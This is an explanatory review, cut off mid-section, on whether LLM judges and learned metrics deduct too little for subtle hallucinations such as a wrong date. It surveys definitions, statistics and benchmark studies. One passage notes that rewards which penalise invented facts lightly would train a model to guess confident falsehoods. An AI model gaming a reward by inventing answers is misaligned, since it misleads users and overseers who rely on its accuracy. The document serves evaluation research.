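# Do LLM judges and reference-free metrics under-penalise subtle hallucinations in fluent text?

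## What LLM judges and semantic metrics do, and what counts as a hallucination

Automatic evaluation uses software rather than people to grade machine-written text. In 2010 the standard tools, BLEU and ROUGE, counted the words and phrases that a text shared with a human-written model answer. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made that method much less useful. Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation* that their text almost always reads well, so readability scores hardly separate one system from another. Comparing a text with a human-written answer also makes little sense if the text may be better. Researchers have therefore turned to other LLMs as graders, and to models trained to output a quality score. In Reiter's view, LLM graders seem to work well in some cases and not in others, and many researchers use them without checking. They could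 check, for example, whether a grader takes off enough points when a text reads well but is partly wrong.

Here is a short answer to the question of whom the United States won its independence from:

> Independence Day is a federal holiday in the United States. It marks the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on August 5, 1776, when the thirteen colonies declared that they were no longer under British rule.

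Everything in the answer is correct except the date, which should be July 4. The answer condenses an example from *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025), in which Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues had a language model alter one date in a correct text.

A human checker can look up the date, but then has to decide how much an error in it matters. The question was about the colonial ruler, and Britain is still the right answer. One checker might deduct two points out of ten, while another who is marking a quiz on dates might give the answer zero.

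An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score a text or choose the better of two. Here it has the question, the answer, its instructions and what it learned about 1776 in training. That training should be enough to check a date this famous, but it would be no help with the date of a board meeting in Leeds. The uncondensed answer contains one more clue, because August 5 conflicts with two details that are still there: the holiday's name, the Fourth of July, and the vote for independence two days earlier, on July 2.

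A similarity metric uses the least information. It takes the answer and a correct version and returns a number for how close they are in meaning. In this example, 34 of the 36 words are identical. Gharsallah and colleagues note that even the learned metrics of this type, which compare meaning rather than spelling, often fail to distinguish fluent hallucinations from true content.

### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

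A hallucination is content in generated text that is false or that the source does not support. The source is the material the model generated the text from, such as a document, retrieved passages, a sentence to translate, or an image.

The "or" in that definition reflects the word's history. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, true or not. With chatbots, which often have no document to work from, it came to mean a fluent but false statement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it in this last sense in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer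 only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the given source. A text can have one without the other. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about an arrest that followed an incident in Belfast. A summary that adds that Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom" is factual but unfaithful, because the added detail is true but isn't in the article. A summary that adds that Belfast is in America is neither factual nor faithful. A text can also be faithful but not factual if the source is wrong or fictional. For example, if a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a model that repeats the address is faithful to the passage, but the claim isn't true of the real London.

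LLM judges often fail to make this distinction. Qi and colleagues built 1,336 summaries, about a third of them clean, a third with a true addition and a third with a false one, and had models sort them into these three groups. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached an F1 score of 0.46, where random guessing gives 0.32 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The models' own knowledge interfered with the sorting, most of all when the addition was true.

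Many papers use a different vocabulary that overlaps with this one, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of competing schemes as a sign that the field has not settled its terms.

Liu and colleagues try to settle them with a formal definition. Every test of hallucination, they argue, assumes a reference world W, which fixes what is true, and a conflict policy P, which says what wins when two authorities disagree. For an input x, each claim c in the output y then comes out as true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

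y hallucinates if and only if, for some claim c in y, T(x, c) = false, given W and P.

The rule counts fewer statements as hallucinations than summarisation research usually does. If claims are checked only against the article, the remark about the United Kingdom is "unknown" and not a hallucination, because the article does not contradict it. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ only because they define hallucination differently.

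The choice of authority also affects verdicts in practice. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had one model answer 160 cardiology questions and a second, smaller model check each claim against passages from European guidelines. They then audited by hand all 606 of the checker's first-pass rejections. In 50, the claim was correct according to another source and the guidelines did not contradict it, and in 37 it followed a different version of the guideline. About one rejection in seven therefore depended on which text was used as the authority.

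### Severity

Severity is how much damage an error does to the meaning or use of a text, as distinct from the number of errors. The formal definition above ignores severity, since a single false claim, however minor, counts as a hallucination. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, contrasts a wrong publication date with an invented court ruling. An error rate counts each as one error.

Wang scored the answers of 21 openly available models on a scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. Zero is a correct answer; scores up to 1 are imprecisions that keep the gist; 1.5 and 2 are moderate factual errors; 2.5 and 3 mislead a typical reader; 3.5 and 4 are confident invention. To summarise the severe end, Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes:

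log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b·m

N is the number of errors of severity m or worse, and b measures how fast that number falls as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Each additional point of severity therefore divides DeepSeek's error count by about 4.5 and Ministral's by about 13. By this measure, DeepSeek's errors extend much further into the severe range. But b is a fragile statistic, and across the 21 models it had almost no correlation with the share of errors that were severe.

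A subtle hallucination is a local, plausible error, such as a wrong date or name, in text that is otherwise correct and fluent. Most of the hallucinations that Masimov and colleagues found were of this type. Of 59 distinct hallucinations that a physician confirmed, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted cut-off or dose, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for instance by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six attributed content to a guideline that does not contain it. Subtle errors can still be serious, since one wrong digit in a dose could hurt someone.

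### What each evaluator receives and returns

A reference is a correct answer, translation or summary, usually written by a person, used as the standard of comparison. A learned metric is a model trained to output a quality or similarity score. The main evaluators can be grouped by their inputs and outputs.

| Evaluator | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge scoring one text | the task, the text, grading instructions, sometimes the source | a score, often with reasons |
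| LLM judge comparing two texts | the task and both texts | the better text, or a tie |
| LLM judge with a reference | the task, the text and a correct answer | a score relative to that answer |
| Learned metric with a reference, such as COMET | the text and the reference, sometimes the source too | a number |
| Learned metric with only the source, such as COMET-QE or CLIPScore | the text and a foreign sentence or an image | a number |

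The three judge set-ups go back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, which is as often as people agreed with one another. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 can judge overall preference, but weaker evidence that it can catch a single wrong date, since two chatbot answers usually differ in many ways at once. Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge scoring one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two answers. Comparing answers in pairs is harder to scale, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

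Scoring one text at a time is still used because many tasks need an absolute grade. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists training reward models, grading against a rubric and giving feedback to students. The judge may be given only a question and a response, as in a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). That prompt asks for some reasoning and then one whole number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. It does not specify how much a wrong date should lower the score.

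*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) calls the text under evaluation the hypothesis h, the correct version the reference r, and everything else the evaluator receives the context c. A reference-free metric lacks r, but it normally computes its score from both h and c, which includes any source text. For example, COMET-QE, which learned from human ratings of translations, receives the foreign sentence along with the translation, so it could in principle detect a wrong date. The paper also cites work in which reference-free metrics did better than reference-based ones when references were few.

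Some evaluators, such as fluency metrics, use only the text and no source. A more unusual example is *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where GPT-4o-mini grades responses about an image from 1 to 5 without the image. The design is defensible there because the tests ask about things that are absent from the image or unreadable in it, so any confident description of them is wrong. It would not suit ordinary captions, which could not be checked without the image.

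### What it means to under-penalise

To under-penalise is to deduct less for an error than competent human graders using the same scale would. Take a correct text t and a copy t′ with one error in it, which experimenters usually obtain by planting the error themselves. Let H be the human score and E the evaluator's score. The amount of under-penalising is the human deduction minus the evaluator's:

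U = [H(t) − H(t′)] − [E(t) − E(t′)]

Suppose human graders give the correct version of the Independence Day answer 9 out of 10 and the version with the wrong date 7, while a judge gives them 10 and 9.5. The humans deduct 2 points for the error and the judge deducts 0.5, so U, the difference between the deductions, is 1.5. U doesn't measure general leniency. A judge that gave 10 and 8 would score both texts one point higher than the humans did, but it would also deduct 2 points for the error, so U would be zero. A negative U means the evaluator penalises the error too heavily.

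A similarity metric has to be put on the same scale as the human score before anyone can tell whether a drop from 0.97 to 0.95 is too small. Human scores are also imperfectly reliable. In Wang's validation study, the average of three raters had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while a single rater had only 0.66, so H should be an average. A judge that compares two texts deducts no points, so the nearest equivalent to under-penalising is preferring the text with the error when human graders prefer the correct one.

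U need not be positive. In the cardiology audit, 235 of the 606 claims that the checker rejected agreed with the guidelines. Wang found that about a third of the LLM judges' scores of 2.0 were too severe, compared with 14% for human raters, and that the judges compressed the severe end of the scale. A judge can therefore penalise moderate errors too heavily and still fail to separate them from the worst ones.

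When U is positive, the evaluator may have missed the error. A physician reviewed 100 claims that Masimov and colleagues' checker had accepted and found five wrong, including one that gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. A stronger model given the same passages had rejected three of the five, so the passages probably contained enough to expose at least those three errors.

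An evaluator can also notice the error and deduct too little. A judge may write in its reasoning that the Declaration dates from July and still give the answer nine out of ten, because the answer is helpful and clear and the prompt asked for one number. Someone who reads only the score won't learn of the error.

An evaluator may also lack the input it needs to detect an error. If a summary changes the day of a board meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, even a capable judge cannot detect the error without the minutes. Only more input will fix this, whereas a better model may help with errors that go unnoticed, and a different scoring rule may help with errors that are penalised too lightly. The score is too high in all three cases, so the cause cannot be identified from the score alone.

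Developers use these scores to rank systems, pick the best of several outputs and filter training data. Ito and colleagues cite a comparison in which COMET-QE was good at catching wrong word order but not numbers that differed between a sentence and its translation. A filter with that weakness lets wrong figures into the next model's training data.

Scores also serve as rewards in training, which pushes a model towards whatever the evaluator rates highly. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that a judge's choices between pairs of answers can be used directly for training. Kalai and colleagues point out that in an exam where a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, the best policy is to guess, and to write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Similarly, a reward that deducts half a point for an invented date and a full point for a vague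 answer would teach a model to invent dates.

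## How to measure whether an evaluator deducts enough

To test an evaluator, researchers need texts with known errors. They can plant an error in a correct text or have people mark the errors in text that a model wrote.

Planting errors makes the comparison simple. The correct text and its damaged copy differ in one place, so a difference between their scores should come from that place. The experimenter can also choose the type and severity of the error. But a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than the errors that models make. Real model output with its errors marked avoids that problem. However, two real answers differ in length, style and completeness as well as accuracy, and there is no correct copy to compare them with. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, also describes an in-between method. Researchers make a model likely to err, for instance by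 withholding the passage it needs, but let it produce its own errors.

Earlier research on summarisation also used the planting method. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) put one, two or three errors into human-written summaries of news articles and conversations, using types of error they had found in machine-written summaries. They listed five conditions for a good metric. Its scores should lie between those of a random summary and the correct one, should fall as the number of errors rises, should do so for every type of error and every kind of text, and should agree with human judgements. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to edit summaries, which gave 889 pairs of summaries that differ by a single error.

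### Five versions of one answer

The Independence Day answer with the wrong date comes from *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), which applies this method to longer answers and to LLM judges. The paper is an extended English version of their 2025 paper, with the same experiments. They turn each correct answer into five versions, A0 to A4, with more and more errors.

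A language model first paraphrases the correct answer to make A0. A parser then picks out the phrases that carry facts, such as dates and quantities. It skips sentence subjects, because changing those could wreck the text. The software drops any phrase that shares a word with the question, has a language model rank the rest by importance, and keeps the top 80%, for example. It divides these phrases into four groups, each mixing more and less important facts. A language model replaces one group with plausible falsehoods to make A1, a further group to make A2, and so on until A4.

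In the Independence Day answer, A1 is the version with the wrong date. A2 also changes the year to 1781 and "two days earlier" to "several days earlier". A3 changes the federal holiday to an unofficial event, the adoption to a proposal, and the date of the vote from July 2 to August 2. A4 calls the country the "United States of the Colonies" and says it gained independence from Spain.

These steps differ in severity. The Independence Day answer names the right colonial ruler until A4. In another example, about who breaks a tie in the US Senate, even A4 names the Vice President. One of the changes in that example's A1 replaces "a total of 264 times" with "approximately 264 times", which is hardly an error. The levels therefore show roughly how many facts are wrong, but not how many points a competent grader would deduct.

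The team checked the method by having a human expert write A0 to A4 for 20 questions. Two evaluators saw the expert's version of each level next to the software's, without knowing which was which. They chose the one that fitted the level better, or accepted or rejected both. At A0 almost every comparison was a tie, so the team excluded that level and analysed the other 80 pairs. The evaluators preferred opposite versions in only two. Overall, the software did slightly better than the expert and met the team's preset standard for being no worse.

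But the two evaluators barely agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases in which the two people give the same verdict, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The evaluators gave the same verdict on 41 of the 80 pairs, compared with about 36 expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.113. People who answer almost at random will tend to give any two sources similar ratings overall, so the validation is weak evidence that the software writes errors as well as an expert does.

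### How the judges did

Gharsallah and colleagues then applied the method to 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia. This gave 500 answers, which six LLM judges scored from 1 to 5. All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with at most 70 billion parameters. Each judge received the correct answer as a reference. For comparison, the team ran claim-based pipelines, which split an answer into single claims and check them against the same reference.

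The team summarised the results with two correlations. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores y follow a straight line as the error level x rises:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Kendall's tau uses only the order. Among all pairs of answers, C is the number in which the answer with the higher level also has the higher score, and D is the number in which it has the lower score. For n answers,

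τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Both statistics run from −1 to 1. Scores should fall as errors accumulate, so −1 is the ideal here.

| Evaluator | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| LLM judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
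| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claim-based (RAGAS) | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim-based, with a separate classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim-based, with a separate classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

The claim-based pipelines did better on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B did worse as a judge than when it only split answers into claims for a small classifier to check, so the gap can't simply be due to weaker models. Prometheus 2, a model trained for grading, had the lowest correlations. It often scored correct answers too low and wrong ones too high, so its average score changed little from level to level. The average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4, where about 20% of the facts were still intact.

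The test favours claim-based scoring, however. Each level changes a similar share of the facts, so a score that measures the share of correct facts will fall in a nearly straight line. A judge that gave A1, A2 and A3 similar scores because all three still name Britain would have a weaker correlation, though not necessarily worse judgement. That defence is weaker because the instructions asked the judges to mark down any inaccuracy. A scale of five whole numbers also produces ties, which can weaken Kendall's tau. The judges were small or mid-sized models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for the much stronger judges available now.

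### Why correlation can hide the problem

An evaluator can correlate perfectly with human graders and still deduct far too little. Suppose humans and two judges score five versions of an answer, from correct to mostly wrong.

| | Humans | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Level 1 | 8 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Level 2 | 6 | 8.6 | 6 |
| Level 3 | 4 | 8.4 | 5 |
| Level 4 | 2 | 8.2 | 1 |
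| Pearson correlation with humans | | 1 | 0.95 |
| Kendall correlation with humans | | 1 | 0.9 |
| Slope | | 0.1 | 1 |

Judge A ranks the versions correctly and spaces them evenly, so both of its correlations are perfect. But it deducts only 0.2 points for every 2 points the humans deduct. It therefore under-penalises the first error by U = 1.8 points and the worst version by U = 7.2 points.

The slope exposes this. It is the number of points by which the evaluator's score E changes, on average, when the human score H changes by one point:

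b = Σ(H − H̄)(E − Ē) / Σ(H − H̄)²

A slope of 1 means the evaluator deducts as much as the humans on average, and Judge A's slope of 0.1 means it deducts a tenth as much. Pearson's r is the slope multiplied by the ratio of the human standard deviation to the evaluator's, s_H/s_E. If a judge compresses all its scores into a narrow band, the slope shrinks but the ratio grows by the same factor, so r stays the same. Any study of whether judges deduct enough must therefore report the slope as well as the correlation.

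Even the slope can mislead, because it is an average. Judge B deducts nothing for the first error, but its slope is still exactly 1 because it deducts more at other levels. The deduction for the first error matters most for subtle hallucinations, so researchers should also report the deduction at each level.

The same problem appears in real data. Gabriel and colleagues planted wrong entities, such as names, in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, averaged 83.76 for the correct summaries and 83.53, 83.36 and 83.21 for summaries with one, two and three errors. FEQA, which turns a summary into questions and checks whether the article gives the same answers, fell from 27.87 to 23.20, 20.05 and 15.81. Both metrics had a correlation of −1.00 with the number of errors, although BERTScore fell by only 0.55 points in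 total and FEQA by 12.06.

Using the score of a random, unrelated summary as the bottom of each scale (80.08 for BERTScore and 1.18 for FEQA) makes the size of these falls comparable. Three errors moved BERTScore 15% of the way from its score for a correct summary to its score for an unrelated one, and moved FEQA 45% of the way. The correlation does not show this threefold difference.

These data and the A0 to A4 study show whether scores fall as errors accumulate, but not which metric deducts the right amount. Calculating U requires human scores for the correct and damaged texts on a common scale, and neither study has them.

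### Unchanged scores, pairs and thresholds

A simpler statistic is the proportion of pairs in which the damaged text gets exactly the same score as the correct one, E(t′) = E(t). It suits tests that measure only whether a judge reacted to an error, such as the FBI benchmark for LLM judges. But an unchanged score does not prove that the judge missed the error. On a five-point scale, a judge may detect a wrong date without deducting a whole point for it.

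Ma and colleagues reported consistency, the share of pairs in which the damaged summary gets a lower score. BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, did best on the edits where workers had to introduce a specified type of error, giving the damaged summary a lower score in 91.9% of those pairs.

It did much worse on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct text scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 50%. The two texts need not come from the same pair, which makes the test harder. Suppose a metric gives one article's correct summary 0.90 and its faulty summary 0.85, and gives another article's summaries 0.60 and 0.55. Consistency is 100%, because the faulty summary scores lower in both pairs. But the second article's correct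 summary scores below the first article's faulty one, so AUROC is 75%.

BARTScore's AUROC was 60.1%. Its scores overlapped so much between articles that no single cut-off could separate correct summaries from faulty ones. The ranking of the metrics also changed: Q², which is based on questions and answers, came eleventh of twelve on consistency but second on AUROC. Consistency is the better guide for choosing between two summaries of the same article, and AUROC for filtering a large collection with a single cut-off. Neither statistic measures how much the evaluator deducts, because a fall of 0.001 counts as much as a fall of two points.

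Once the developer has chosen a cut-off, the evaluator gives a verdict on each text, and balanced accuracy becomes useful:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of faulty texts flagged + share of correct texts passed)

Ordinary accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. If 2% of texts are faulty, an evaluator that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as that of an evaluator that flags everything.

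### Clean controls and right reasons

Suppose a judge gives the correct Independence Day answer 10, the version with the wrong date 9, and a harmless paraphrase of the correct answer also 9. The judge deducts as much for the change of wording as for the wrong date. The paraphrase is a clean control, a correct text that should lose no points. If c is the control, the deduction for the error is E(c) − E(t′), which here is 9 − 9 = 0.

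A0 is a clean control in this sense because it is a correct paraphrase. But Gharsallah and colleagues did not test other edits that leave the facts unchanged. They cite evidence that adding empty sentences can raise the scores some specialised fact-checking models give, and they name such controls as the next step for their method.

Controls matter just as much when a judge gives verdicts instead of scores. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. They took 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced and asked which document specified a given technology on a given date. The faulty answer cited the old standard for a date after its replacement. The control cited the same standard for an earlier date, when it was still correct.

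In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the strongest judges. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 correct controls, so its balanced accuracy was 49%, slightly below chance. Without the controls, it would have looked like a very good judge. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 caught 46 outdated citations and flagged none of the controls, for a balanced accuracy of 98%. Adding two worked examples to Qwen's prompt cut its false alarms from 43 to 5, which suggests that its instructions were part of the problem.

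A judge can also deduct the right number of points for the wrong reason. If it takes two points off the Independence Day answer for wordiness, U may be zero even though the judge missed the error in the date. Shah and colleagues therefore made the judges pick a reason from a list, and counted an error as caught only if the judge chose the reason that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

The choice of rule hardly mattered for strong judges with enough evidence. Given the abstracts of both documents, GPT-5.5 caught 46 faults and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43 under either rule, while Claude Opus 4.5's count fell from 38 to 37. The rule made more difference when a judge had less evidence. In the pilot, when Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

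The largest differences came from a side study of Indian rules on rooftop solar power. Requiring the right reason cut Qwen 2.5 14B's catch rate from 62% to 33% and Gemma 4 26B's from 76% to 24%. These figures are much less reliable than those for internet standards. Human checkers disagreed with the answer key's outcome on 18 of 60 candidate cases, which the team then dropped, and judged only 57% of a sample of supposedly correct answers to be correct. The software that decided whether a judge had given the right reason agreed with a human on only 35 of 50 replies (70%), below the planned minimum of 95%. Shah and colleagues treat the side study as descriptive only. It suggests that counting every objection as a catch can greatly overstate how well weaker judges perform, and that researchers need to test the scoring of reasons before they rely on it.

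### Planted errors and real ones

Results on planted errors don't always carry over to real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) uses F1 to measure how well models find the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors but 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. A planted error is a local change to a clean text, whereas real errors are mixed up with everything else the model wrote. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, though. Planted errors may therefore be good enough for comparing evaluators, even when the scores greatly overstate how many real errors an evaluator would catch.

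Errors that people insert by hand can also be harder to detect than real ones. The metrics that Ma and colleagues tested mostly had an AUROC of 50–70% on the hand-edited summaries, compared with 70–84% on machine-written summaries of articles from the same news collection. Hand edits can be very subtle. One article described a burglary in which the thieves came through a lift shaft shared by several businesses. When a worker changed "communal" to "private" in the summary, only 4 of the 12 metrics scored the original higher. When another worker changed the lift shaft to a staircase, 9 metrics did.

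*Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who argue that planted errors are fundamentally unlike real translation hallucinations, some of which have little or nothing to do with the original sentence. This difference matters more for tests of severe hallucinations than for tests of a single wrong date.

Gabriel and colleagues planted realistic types of error and still found a large gap between these and real model errors. The correlation between BERTScore and the number of errors was −1.00 on planted errors, but on model-written summaries annotated by people it was −0.17 for BBC articles and 0.03 for conversations. FEQA did no better on these summaries, at 0.04 and −0.03. Part of the drop arises because the planted-error correlations are calculated from only three averages, in which most of the noise cancels out, while each of the others is calculated from 250 individual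 summaries. But a developer checking whether a single summary is wrong faces that noise too.

There is also evidence that detectors trained on planted errors can catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector entirely on errors planted in scientific peer reviews, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without hallucinations, for a balanced accuracy of 89%. Because real hallucinations were so rare, this meant roughly 250 false alarms for 20 correct detections. The detector would have looked far more practical in a test with equal numbers of reviews with and without hallucinations.

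### When the labels are wrong

Real output is useful for testing only if its labels are correct. Many benchmarks use software that compares each answer with a short reference answer and labels it as hallucinated if the two do not match. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, checked such labels against human ones. They had three small models answer 300 questions, and one person labelled all 900 answers. A second person independently labelled 300 of those answers, and the two people agreed well (kappa = 0.808).

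The main problem was confusing faithfulness with factuality. Suppose the reference answer to the independence question is just "Great Britain", and a model answers "Great Britain, then ruled by George III". The addition is true but not in the reference, so the answer is hallucinated by the standard of faithfulness but correct by the standard of factuality, which the human labels used.

When Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a faithfulness prompt, its kappa with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. In the worst case, it wrongly labelled 144 of 300 answers as hallucinated and missed no real hallucinations. A factuality prompt raised its kappa to between 0.62 and 0.78. The choice of prompt mattered much less for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored between 0.69 and 0.76 with either one. Much of the effect came from true information added to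 the answers. When the team removed extra material, the share of correct answers mislabelled under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Older methods made opposite kinds of errors. ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping words, mostly missed hallucinations. A model that strictly checked whether the answer followed from the reference made almost all its errors by labelling correct answers as hallucinated.

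Labelling errors can make a good judge seem inaccurate. If a benchmark labels true additions as hallucinations, a judge that rightly deducts nothing for them will seem to under-penalise. If it labels false answers as correct, a judge that rightly marks them down will seem too strict. Even accurate labels of this type show only whether an answer contains a hallucination, not how many points a judge should deduct for it.

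## How often LLM judges miss small factual errors

The best-known evidence that LLM judges miss small errors comes from *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), in which Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues built a benchmark called FBI. They had GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, answer 500 prompts and then make its own answers worse in 22 specified ways. Students compared each altered answer with the original and kept it as an error only if it deserved a lower score.

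The benchmark contains 2,400 altered answers. Of these, 483 have factual errors, such as a wrong name, a year that is off by a century, or a statement turned into its opposite. Among those 483, 69 omit an important fact, which is not a hallucination. Another 1,401 answers have faults in writing, reasoning or following instructions, and 516 are harmless rewrites that should lose no points.

GPT-4-Turbo then scored the original and altered answers separately, without a reference. With a plain prompt for an explanation and a score, the factual error left the score unchanged in 54% of cases. More detailed prompts, with a rubric (written grading criteria) or instructions to look specifically for hallucinations, seemed to make things worse.

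| Prompt | Score unchanged by a factual error | Score unchanged by a harmless rewrite | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 67% | 83% | 16 |
| Explanation and score | 54% | 71% | 17 |
| With a rubric | 73% | 96% | 23 |
| Told to look for hallucinations | 74% | 96% | 22 |
| Both | 76% | 97% | 21 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for more of the factual errors, but it also did so for 29% of the harmless rewrites. The last column shows how much more often the score changed for a factual error than for a harmless rewrite, and by that measure the detailed prompts did slightly better. The comparison is rough, because the harmless rewrites come from all kinds of question and the figures don't separate rises in score from falls. Still, with the detailed prompts GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for only about a quarter of the factual errors.

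The rubric prompts allowed only scores from 1 to 3, which left little room to deduct for one wrong date. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

The other general-purpose models did worse than GPT-4-Turbo. With the plain prompt, they left the score unchanged for 73% to 95% of factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo did much better on faulty reasoning than on factual errors, leaving the score unchanged in only 22% to 43% of cases, depending on the prompt. A judge can redo a calculation using only the text, but to catch a wrong date it has to know or suspect that the date is wrong.

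Even with its best prompt, and with the original and the damaged answer side by side, GPT-4-Turbo failed to choose the original in 42% of the factual cases.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also checked whether judges had noticed errors without deducting points for them. In cases where the score had not changed, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to search the judge's explanation for any mention of a mistake. Some explanations did mention one, but counting these as detections improved the results only a little, so the judges had probably overlooked most of the errors.

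### The results with a reference

When GPT-4-Turbo also received the original answer as a reference, it gave a perfect score to 11% of the answers with factual errors. This figure is not directly comparable with the 54% found without a reference, because the two tests count failures differently. If a judge gives both the original and the damaged answer 9 out of 10, this counts as a failure in the test without a reference because the score did not change, but as a success in the test with one because the damaged answer did not get full marks.

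A judge can therefore do well on the second measure just by rarely giving full marks. Llama-3-70B gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, which made it look like the best judge in the study. But it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites, compared with 63% for GPT-4-Turbo. The grading model Prometheus 2 gave full marks to 62% of the answers with factual errors and to 38% of the harmless rewrites.

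The FBI study is strong evidence that the judges of early 2024 often failed to react to errors. It does not measure how much the judges under-penalised those errors, because the students decided only that each error deserved some deduction, not how large it should be.

### Word, sentence and paragraph

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, a Korean study from later in 2024, Son, Ko and colleagues took answers that people had rated above 4 out of 5, many of them about Korean culture, and had a person insert false information. The changes affected a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph. To avoid the problem of scales, the team ignored the scores and checked whether the judges' written feedback identified the error.

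| Size of the change | Answers | Found by GPT-4o | Found by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

The word-level changes are the closest match to subtle hallucinations, and the two judges together caught only one of them in 68 attempts. The sample is small, especially for paragraphs, and the subject matter may have been unusually hard for models trained mostly on English. It was also hard for people, as the team discarded 34 other altered answers because its three human reviewers could not confirm the errors.

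Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the misses, though. When the judges saw the original and altered answers together, GPT-4o correctly identified 26 of the 54 errors and Claude 32, so they must have been able to recognise many of the errors they had missed when reading a single answer. The comparison showed them where to look, but it also led them to report differences that didn't exist. GPT-4o gave a false reason for its choice in 13 cases and Claude in 16.

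The team also tested two reward models, which output a score directly and are often used to train chatbots. One scored the original higher in only 43% of pairs and the other in only 39%, both worse than guessing.

### Newer judges with a list of things to check

Many newer evaluation systems give the judge a rubric of separate criteria instead of asking for one overall score. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the system adds up the results. Researchers can then test each of the judge's decisions separately.

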